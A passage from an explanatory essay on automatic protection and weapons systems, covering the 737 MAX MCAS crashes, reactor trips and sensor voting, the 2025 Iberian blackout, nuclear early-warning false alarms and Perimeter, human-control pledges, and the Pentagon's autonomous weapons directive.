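| What pilots knew | Briefed on it, and checked that it was on | Not in the flight manual or crew training |

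The last row is from Newser's *737 Max Sensor Faulted in Lion Air Crash* for MCAS and from Edwards for Auto GCAS. The row matters because the Lion Air pilots could have stopped MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. A different crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. But the crew did not fully report what had happened, and the airline put the jet back into service with the faulty sensor.

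Albright (2019), a pilot who writes about air safety, warns that blaming Boeing could obscure the need for better pilot training. The earlier flight gives his argument some support, because its crew found the right remedy and survived. But it does little to justify the original design, which depended on pilots quickly diagnosing a fault in a function that nobody had told them about, while other false warnings distracted them.

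Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, also found that the most probable cause of its crash was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by false sensor data. American investigators agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. By the time of the crash, pilots knew that MCAS existed, and the Ethiopian crew did cut power to the motor. At the aircraft's high speed they could not move the tail far enough by hand, and MCAS acted again after they restored the power. Pilots who know about an automatic function may therefore still be unable to counter it if the remedy stops working within seconds.

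Narrowing a system's task limits when it should act, but not the harm it does when its information is wrong. Each MCAS command was small and pilots could reverse it, which may be why the hazard seemed moderate. The commands caused harm because they were repeated, close to the ground, with a crew who did not understand them.

### Why a reactor can shut itself down

Nuclear reactors have a better fallback than aircraft, which cannot stop in the air. Sensors measure conditions such as power, temperature, pressure and coolant flow. If a reading passes a preset limit, the protection system trips the reactor by inserting control rods that absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction.

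In pressurised water reactors, a common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The trip cuts the current to the electromagnets, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. The rods also fall if the electricity supply fails, so this fault causes a shutdown rather than preventing one. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand, but an automatic trip does not need their approval.

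Suppose a needless reactor trip costs $1 million in lost output, and failing to stop a serious accident costs $100 billion. Tripping the reactor is then worthwhile if the probability of such an accident exceeds about 1 in 100,000. A human check would have to be almost perfect to be worth the delay, because missing even a tiny share of necessary trips would cost more than the check saved by preventing needless ones.

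Shutdown is close to a safe state, but the fuel keeps producing heat as radioactive material in it decays. If a reactor has run at constant power P₀ for T seconds, its heat output t seconds after shutdown is roughly

P = 0.066 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)].

A reactor that has run for a year still produces heat at about 6 per cent of full power one second after shutdown, 1 per cent after an hour and 0.5 per cent after a day. For a reactor producing 3,000 MW of heat, 0.5 per cent is 15 MW, enough to boil away about six litres of water a second. Operators therefore have to keep cooling the fuel long after shutdown.

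At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors tripped correctly when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then flooded most of the backup power equipment, and the cores of three reactors melted. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor also tripped within seconds, and emergency pumps started automatically. The operators then misread the state of the cooling system and reduced the pumps' flow, and about half of the core melted. In both accidents, the trip gave operators only a limited time to cool the fuel.

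After a reactor shuts down automatically without need, operators can keep the fuel cool while they look for the fault. A warning system for nuclear attack has no comparable action for the time people need to investigate, because a launch is irreversible and waiting does not stop incoming missiles.

### Voting between sensors

Designers can reduce both kinds of error by using several sensors and a voting rule. Suppose each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of signalling a trip when nothing is wrong, and a 1 per cent chance of failing to signal one when it is needed. If the sensors fail independently, the chances are as follows.

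| Rule for a trip | False trip | Failure to trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of two | About 2% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | About 2% |
| Any two of three | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |
| Any two of four | About 0.06% | About 0.0004% |

If two independent sensors each have a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 1 per cent chance of missing a real emergency, the system's error rates depend on how many sensors must agree before it trips. When either sensor can trip it alone, the probability of a false trip is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent, and the probability of missing a real emergency is 0.01² = 0.01 per cent. Requiring both sensors to agree swaps these two probabilities.

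For any two of three, there are three ways for exactly two sensors to be wrong, and one way for all three to be wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent.

A two-of-three vote is three times as likely to fail to trip as a one-of-two vote, but about 67 times less likely to trip falsely. With four sensors, staff can take one out of service for testing and still use a two-of-three vote.

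The best rule depends on whether a missed activation or a false one is worse. A reactor needs a very low chance of failing to trip, while MCAS needed a low chance of acting wrongly, because pilots can usually fly a 737 MAX safely without it. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and leave MCAS off if they disagreed. Like a rule that requires two out of two sensors to call for action, this reduces false activations but increases missed ones. Boeing also limited how often MCAS could act and improved the manuals and pilot training.

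All of these figures assume independence. Suppose instead that one in ten sensor failures has a cause that affects every sensor, such as a bad calibration procedure. Each sensor still fails 1 per cent of the time, but 0.1 per cent is now a shared failure and 0.9 per cent is separate. For any two of three, the chance of failing to trip becomes about

0.001 + 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 per cent.

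This is four times the original figure. Where either of two sensors is enough, the figure rises from 0.01 to about 0.11 per cent, 11 times as high. Adding more identical sensors cannot bring either figure below 0.1 per cent, and if every failure is shared, three sensors are no more reliable than one.

Software copied onto many machines is especially prone to correlated failure, since one defective security update can disable them within minutes. Designers can reduce this risk by measuring different quantities, buying equipment from different makers and separating the power supplies. A reactor might trip on either high pressure or high temperature, for example, so that one bad pressure calibration does not disable both triggers. LeClair and colleagues recommend a similar separation for small aircraft, in which the collision system and the autopilot work independently.

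The same arithmetic applies to a human reviewer who looks only at the display that the sensors feed.

### When protecting each part brings down the whole

Power grids contain large numbers of automatic relays. A relay measures a quantity such as current or voltage and opens a circuit breaker if the reading passes a limit. This disconnects a line, transformer or generator before it is damaged. Disconnection is close to a safe state for a single machine, but the grid loses a machine that may have been helping to keep the others running.

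At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member panel in March 2026. The *Expert Panel Final Report* describes a combination of causes centred on a rapid rise in voltage. No earlier blackout in continental Europe had involved a cascade driven by rising voltage.

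Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish generators were absorbing it that morning, so each one that disconnected pushed the voltage up and made others more likely to disconnect.

In the half hour before the collapse, operators had reduced exports to France and reconnected lines in order to calm unstable swings in the grid. The measures worked, but they also raised the voltage. Then, from 12:32, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules had most of these plants absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, rather than in response to the voltage, so they absorbed less just as the grid needed them to absorb more. The main losses followed quickly:

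| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, losing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, losing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400 kV network was at 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025). That was below even the 420 kV limit used in most of Europe. But the relay that tripped the transformer was measuring the voltage on its other side, which connected to local wind and solar plants, and that voltage had exceeded the relay's setting. A relay can therefore respond correctly to the voltage it measures while the main network is still within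 its limits.

A simple model shows why timing and margins matter. Suppose that each megawatt lost raises the voltage enough to disconnect another k megawatts. An initial loss of x then grows to x + kx + k²x + …, which equals x / (1 − k) if k is below 1. An initial loss of 355 MW grows to 710 MW if k is 0.5 and to 3,550 MW if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the losses continue until something else stops them. Each of the three main losses in Spain was larger than the one before, but their ratios do not measure k directly because other changes were also raising the voltage.

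Spain's rules made k larger by leaving little margin between normal operating voltages and those at which generators could disconnect. The 400 kV network was allowed to reach 435 kV, but generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some relays had settings below the required limits, and that some acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) adds that at least ten disconnections did not meet requirements, though the panel could not establish what caused most of the disconnections.

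Some relays in the blackout worked correctly, but others disconnected equipment too early. Correcting their settings would not have removed the danger altogether, because even a correctly set relay has to disconnect its machine at some voltage, and that disconnection can push the voltage higher for the machines still connected. Unlike a correlated failure, a cascade needs no shared fault, because each disconnection creates the conditions for the next even if every relay works correctly.

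The owner of a generator pays for damaged equipment, while most of the harm from a blackout falls on millions of other people. An owner who considers only the equipment will choose a lower disconnection voltage than is best for the grid. There is no public evidence that Spanish owners did this deliberately, but the incentive is a good reason for someone other than the owner to check the settings.

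A second layer of automation also failed to stop the collapse. When a grid has too little generation, its frequency falls, and automatic systems disconnect some customers to restore the balance. These systems worked as designed in Spain and Portugal. But disconnecting customers also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage, so it was a poor remedy for a cascade driven by high voltage. Engineers had prepared mainly for a shortage of generation.

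More automation might have helped elsewhere. Spanish operators had to connect shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings briefly lowered the voltage. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the capacity was connected, and operators could not connect the rest in the 22 seconds between the Granada trip and the loss of step with Europe. The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors, where a false action does little lasting harm because the device can be switched off again.

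The relays on the lines to France probably kept the disturbance from spreading further by separating Spain from the rest of Europe. Other relays disconnected equipment before it burned out, which may have made it easier to restore power by the next morning. Automatic protection helped to spread the blackout, but removing it would have been dangerous.

The grid collapse also triggered automatic shutdowns at Spain's running reactors and at a plant in France. Diesel generators powered the Spanish reactors' cooling systems because the grid could not. The shutdowns put each reactor in a safe state, but together they removed a large source of electricity that could not return quickly.

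Investigators are still determining who broke which rules. In April 2026, Spain's competition regulator opened nearly 100 cases against energy companies, but said this did not make any of them responsible for the 2025 blackout (González, 2026, *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*). By December 3, it had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements (El Español, 2026, *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*). Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had blamed incorrect disconnections and called for a review of relay settings, but its parent company faces one of the most serious cases.

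The panel also recommended that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal conditions. A relay with a low setting may trip on an ordinary day, and almost nobody notices because the rest of the grid easily covers the loss. If engineers treat that trip as a false action and correct the setting, the relay is less likely to disconnect its generator when the grid needs it.

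## Nuclear early warning and control over retaliation

A land-based nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. That is far longer than a Patriot crew has, but detecting the launch, checking it and passing on an order take up most of that time, so the president may have only a few minutes to decide. Armies let Trophy fire by itself because time is short, and nuclear powers have automated the detection of an attack for the same reason. However, there is no public evidence that any nuclear power lets a machine order a nuclear launch.

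### From a flash of heat to a launch order

The American warning system uses satellites and ground radars to look for missiles. The satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, which computers compare with the signatures of known missiles. Minutes later, the radars pick up the missiles themselves. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this pairing an important cross-check, because natural events can look like exhaust to a satellite but rarely produce a matching radar track. The results went to NORAD, the US-Canadian command in Colorado that analysed them, and to three other command posts, including Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

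Automation goes beyond detection. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, write that many countries have also automated parts of missile targeting and of command and control, usually with fixed if-then rules. People still decide whether to launch, and the automated functions inform that decision or carry it out.

A president would have to decide quickly whether to retaliate. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive. A 1975 RAND report, republished by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitudes about seven minutes after that order. If officers need six minutes to assess the alarm, as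 they did in 1979, the missiles would reach high altitudes about 16 to 20 minutes after the alarm.

A missile from a submarine near the coast could land sooner than that. On October 3, 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for such a missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that the Pentagon woke Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, who later said he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

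Launching in those minutes would not protect anyone from the incoming warheads. It would only save land-based missiles that the attack might destroy in their silos. In the threshold p > F / (F + M), the harm from a false action (F) is a nuclear war started by mistake. The harm from a missed threat (M) is only the difference between retaliating with those missiles and retaliating without them, since the cities are lost either way. If F is 1,000 times M, a launch makes sense only when the attack is at least 99.9 per cent certain.

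M is much larger for a state that would lose all its ability to retaliate, because an enemy who knew this might be more willing to attack.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any day. The warning system never misses an attack, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on any day. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one. The probability that an alarm is real is

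0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1 per cent, even though detection is perfect.

The real system raised serious alarms more often than that. According to Hart and Goldwater, American officers held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about detections that might threaten North America. Four alarms, or one every 137 days on average, led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. None reached the next level, which brings in the president. With the illustrative chance of attack, an alarm that led to a threat assessment conference would be real about 0.14 per cent of the time.

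A second sensor makes alarms much more reliable if its false alarms are independent of the first sensor's. If satellites and radars each raise a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, independent false alarms will coincide on only one day in a million, and about 91 per cent of joint alarms will be real. But if 1 per cent of false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors, only about 48 per cent of joint alarms will be real.

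If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 100 per day, an alarm from a single sensor is real about 91 per cent of the time, and officers would be right to take it more seriously. But the 1 in 100 would be a guess made by frightened people, and 91 per cent is still well short of 99.9 per cent.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, the displays at NORAD and other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Software that simulated such an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow reached the live warning system. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) gives the popular version, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive considers this a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated.

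Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not on it.

Nobody could dismiss this attack as implausible, because its programmers had designed it to look real, but the other sensors showed that it was false. In a memo to Carter attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display.

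Brown told Carter that officers had conclusively judged the alarm false in less than six minutes and that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Wright says missile crews did go on higher alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Another National Security Archive posting reports that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles. Both accounts conflict with Brown's, and he had a reason to reassure the president about a system his department ran.

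The alarms of June 1980 began with a faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On June 3, the chip began changing some of the zeros to twos at random. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. The command's duty officer sent crews to their bombers with orders to start the engines.

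Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts.

The officers had good information and correctly concluded that there was no attack, but they took much longer to stop reacting because their checklists still required crews to go to their planes. A Pentagon officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but this set off further procedures. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. On June 6, the fault recurred while NORAD was running the same equipment to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

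NORAD changed the format of the test messages, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The Air Force also spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

### How close the United States came to a launch

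Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. But GAO wrote that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and it testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements can be reconciled. Starting a bomber's engines is reversible and many steps short of an attack, but Soviet officers might have seen the bombers preparing and responded with an alert of their own.

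Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that the same errors could have been much more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Such a test had taken place in March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, when the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in an exercise and one seemed to be on a course that might reach the United States. If the two events had coincided, the sensors would have shown real missiles while NORAD's messages reported hundreds.

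One of the alarms almost reached Carter. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that Odom called Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which would date the calls to November 1979. But his details also resemble the alarm of June 3, 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and at one point showed 2,020 land-based missiles in addition to the 200 shown earlier, so he may have combined two incidents.

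### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite warning centre near Moscow. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the Soviet Union had just added satellites to its warning system in the hope of having about 30 minutes to respond to an attack, compared with 15 using ground radars alone.

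Forden and colleagues think the satellite detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. It viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally kept reflected light to a minimum. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up so that the clouds could reflect sunlight towards the satellite. This is a reconstruction, but it fits the Soviet Union's next step of having another satellite monitor the same fields from a different angle.

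Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he added that the computer had rated the alert's reliability "highest" and that he doubted a real signal could have passed all 28 or 29 of the computer's checks so easily. Radar operators told him they saw no missiles, although ground radars could not have seen one from Montana until about halfway through its flight. Although he later put the odds of a false alarm at 50-50, he reported a malfunction and waited 23 minutes to find out whether he was right.

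His main argument would have failed in 1979, when the display showed the kind of mass attack he expected. It could also fail against a small real attack on the leadership. Checking whether an alarm fits a likely plan of attack is useful, but an independent sensor is a better test because it does not depend on guessing the enemy's strategy.

The BBC says that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, disagrees. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), he says that "nobody would've pressed the button". The alert went automatically to higher command centres, Petrov could neither order nor stop a launch, and the leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. Podvig also co-wrote the 2000 article that called the incident "all but disastrous".

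His later view is more convincing because it takes account of how Soviet forces worked, though nobody can be sure that frightened leaders would have followed the plan. If he is right, the most important safeguard was the policy of waiting for explosions before retaliating, which applied whoever was on duty.

### Perimeter

Waiting is dangerous because the first explosions might kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. In the 1980s, Soviet engineers built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to deal with this problem. Russia has not published the design, but the National Security Archive and David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describe roughly the following sequence.

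| Step | Who or what carries it out |
|---|---|
| Activate the system in a crisis | Senior leaders |
| Detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory | Sensors |
| Check for contact with political and military leaders | Communications equipment |
| Decide to launch the command rockets | A few officers in a deep bunker |
| Send launch orders to the missiles in their silos | Command rockets, by radio as they fly |

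Hoffman writes that the Soviet Union considered and rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter. The system was therefore semi-automatic, provided the officers were free in practice to refuse to launch. They would have been cut off from their commanders, with explosions overhead and little information except what the system gave them, so the share of false launches they would have caught (r) may have been low. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that so few people and so much automation stood between the sensors and a launch.

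The best argument for Perimeter is that it could make an accidental war less likely. Leaders who believe they could not retaliate after the first explosion have to decide whether to launch using satellite data that may be wrong. If they know that retaliation will follow anyway, they can wait to see whether a nuclear explosion occurs. An explosion is much better evidence of an attack than a satellite warning, which sunlight on clouds can falsely trigger.

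Suppose that a serious false alarm reaches the leadership once every ten years, and that the chance of the leaders launching by mistake each time is 1 in 100 without Perimeter and 1 in 1,000 with it. Perimeter then lowers the yearly risk of a mistaken launch by the leaders from 10 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. It makes the world safer only if the yearly risk that Perimeter itself causes a mistaken launch is below 9 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the evidence to replace them with real ones. Engineers can test the sensors and the rockets, but not how the whole system behaves in a nuclear crisis.

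Its conditions are also less independent than they look, because a single accidental explosion near Moscow could both set off the sensors and cut off the leadership. Switching the system on only in a crisis shortens the period in which such an accident could trigger a launch, but during a crisis nuclear weapons are being moved and people are most likely to believe that an attack has begun.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to deter an American attack. It could still have calmed Soviet leaders, who knew about it.

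Countries can also assure retaliation in other ways. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed, which leaves the decision to people. Wright argues that American submarines make early launch unnecessary. Using 2015 figures, he calculates that losing all 450 land-based missiles would still leave 1,050 warheads at sea, and he thinks it absurd that Russia would fear 1,500 warheads but not 1,050. He wants the United States to remove the option of launching on warning from its war plans. Officials have replied that a president should have every option, and that putting missiles back on alert in a crisis could start a dangerous race. Wright answers that the United States would have no reason to put them back on alert if its plans no longer included a quick launch.

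His argument is strong for a country with many hard-to-find submarines, but weaker for one with a few vulnerable missiles. Horowitz and colleagues expect that the states most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation. In 2019, two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that even the United States needed an automated response system, because faster and stealthier weapons were leaving the president too little time. Submarines do not fully solve this problem, since a crew at sea still needs an order. But more protected command posts, or a clear line of succession, could provide that order without giving a machine the decision.

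### Promises to keep a person in control

Only the president can order the United States to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing that decision. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. The word "informing" means the promise covers the warnings a president receives as well as the order to fire.

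Congress put a narrower principle into law in December 2024. Under the defence authorisation act for 2025, it is US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The provision creates no penalties or inspections, and it does not rule out software that filters warnings or recommends a response.

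On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was China's first such statement with the United States, but the two governments did not define human control or agree on how to verify it. The Soviet Perimeter system might have met the commitment, since officers in a bunker made the final decision.

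There has been little progress since then. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI at APEC Summit*. The outlet, citing the South China Morning Post, also reported that Russia, China and the United States were seeking an agreement on human control at the APEC summit in Shenzhen.

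Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met there on November 19, 2026. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda*, they declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but announced no concrete agreement. Neither Kang nor Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* mentions a pledge on human control, and Gulf News notes that the declaration set no deadline or format for the talks. The day before the meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) said that a commitment by the leaders, with clear directives to begin such dialogues, would be significant. The leaders made the commitment but have not published any directives.

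New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that the use of AI in nuclear forces may now be a more promising subject for agreement than other nuclear issues. A promise not to automate launch is easier to obtain because a government with no wish to do so gives up little by making it. Verifying the promise is much harder, because the satellites used to count missile silos cannot show whether the software in a command post requires human approval for a launch.

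## Rules that give local defence more freedom to act

The American promise to keep a person in control of nuclear decisions does not cover other weapons. The main US policy on autonomy in those weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. It requires senior officials to give most autonomous weapons an extra review, but exempts human-supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a ship or a base.

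### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The definition includes supervised systems, so a Phalanx gun in automatic mode counts even if a sailor is ready to press hold fire.

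A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole class, such as every aircraft of one model. This allows slightly more freedom than semi-automatic mode, because the machine may control when it fires at a selected target. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can also count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew fire it where it will probably find only the target they chose.

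An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. They check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the weapon will stop or prompt an operator for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. Before fielding, they also want evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways, and that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings that could make it fail. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

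It is hard to tell how demanding this review is. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. In 2023 officials told campaigners they could not comment on specific weapons.

### The exemption for local defence

A supervised autonomous weapon can skip the senior review if it meets all of these conditions:

| Condition | Example that would fail it |
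|---|---|
| An operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage | A missile that nobody can recall |
| It selects only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people | A sentry gun that fires at soldiers |
| It provides local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks | A drone that searches a region for launchers |
| It protects an installation or platform with people | A gun guarding an empty depot |

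Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Trophy all seem to meet the directive's conditions, although Trophy is a less clear case. The directive requires that people be able to stop a system before it does unacceptable damage, and nobody can halt an individual Trophy shot. Trophy therefore qualifies only if the damage from one wrong shot is acceptable. The directive does not define "unacceptable", "local defense" or "time-critical".

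Exempt weapons still need realistic testing and a legal review, and officials are supposed to document why the exemption applies. Some jammers and other weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt even if no person supervises them.

Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the ordinary checks are enough for defences of bases and ships, which have existed for decades. He writes that the Navy has used Phalanx safely since 1980. This overstates its safety, since a Phalanx killed an officer on USS Iwo Jima, but its record is still good for a weapon that so many ships carry.

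The exemption is harder to defend when a weapon's operating environment changes. A weapon that has passed the senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially, but an exempt weapon doesn't, as long as its new use also fits the exemption. Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from a system that worked at the edge of space and applied it to airspace full of friendly aircraft. If the directive had existed at the time, Patriot would probably have been exempt, and that change would not have needed senior officials' approval. In a review, the officials might not have noticed that Patriot's description of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, but they would have had to consider the risk to aircraft that were not targets.

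Ordinary oversight also has gaps. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Only three of the ten authorised posts were filled in the office that helps teach the responsible AI guidelines. The survey is weak evidence about missile defence because its sample was small and included surveillance and planning tools. Still, the findings give some reason to doubt that ordinary oversight will catch what a senior review would have caught.

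### No approval for each shot

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. The same standard applies whether or not a weapon goes through the senior review.

Horowitz explains that the drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". In his view, a person exercises judgement by authorising force and switching the weapon on. When a Phalanx crew switch to automatic mode during a large raid, they have exercised that judgement, even though the gun selects each target.

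Horowitz applies the same reasoning to a future air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to find its target where jamming has cut all communications. Nobody could overrule it after launch, but a commander would have authorised the attack and an operator would have fired the missile. The argument is convincing when little can change between the human decision and the strike. A crew who switch on automatic fire know roughly what will be near the ship for the next minute, but someone who sends an aircraft to hunt bombers for three hours knows much less about what it will meet. Horowitz partly accepts this, since he expects autonomy to work best on "cleaner" battlefields and thinks a tank would need much more human oversight.

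American officials have often described the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons as stricter than it is. In 2021 General Mike Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, said a person had to take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human, and that he thought this was well within current policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that no Pentagon policy required this. The confusion matters because the military can end a voluntary practice without publicly changing any rules.

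### What the 2023 version added

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Person able to intervene | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person |
| Targets of exempt defences | Anything except people | Materiel |
| Installations with people | Static defence | Static defence, including by weapons located elsewhere |
| Platforms with people | Onboard defence | Onboard or networked defence |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption for automatic fire | Exempt if supervised and aimed at materiel |
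| Cyber capabilities | Outside the directive | Outside the directive |

*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a Pentagon news article, described the core of the policy as unchanged. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) likewise found that the update clarified the policy rather than changing it substantially. This is fair for the definition of an autonomous weapon. The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covered weapons that need no further intervention by a "human operator". The update dropped the word "human", but the meaning stayed the same because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. However, the exemption grew in two important ways.

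One change was to let a weapon be located away from the people it protects. This suits a modern air defence network, where a radar on one hill may guide a launcher on another. But it removes a safeguard that Scharre and Horowitz had pointed out, because a supervisor 100 km away cannot disconnect faulty hardware by hand.

It is unclear from the text whether such a weapon may keep firing if the network fails and nobody is on site, although Breaking Defense concludes that it may. The exemption covers only supervised weapons, and every weapon is supposed to stop or request instructions if it cannot complete an attack as intended. But whether a weapon counts as supervised depends on whether designers gave operators a way to intervene, not on whether the connection works that day. A sentence stating what the weapon must do when it loses contact would remove the doubt.

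The other change in the directive exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even when the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack.

The directive's exclusion of cyber capabilities creates an odd boundary. The directive covers a machine that automatically jams an enemy radar, although it exempts it from the senior review, but does not cover a program that automatically breaks into the radar's computer and disables it. Both could have the same effect on the radar, and malicious software may also spread to other computers, which a jamming signal cannot do.

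### A new doctrine and an overdue revision

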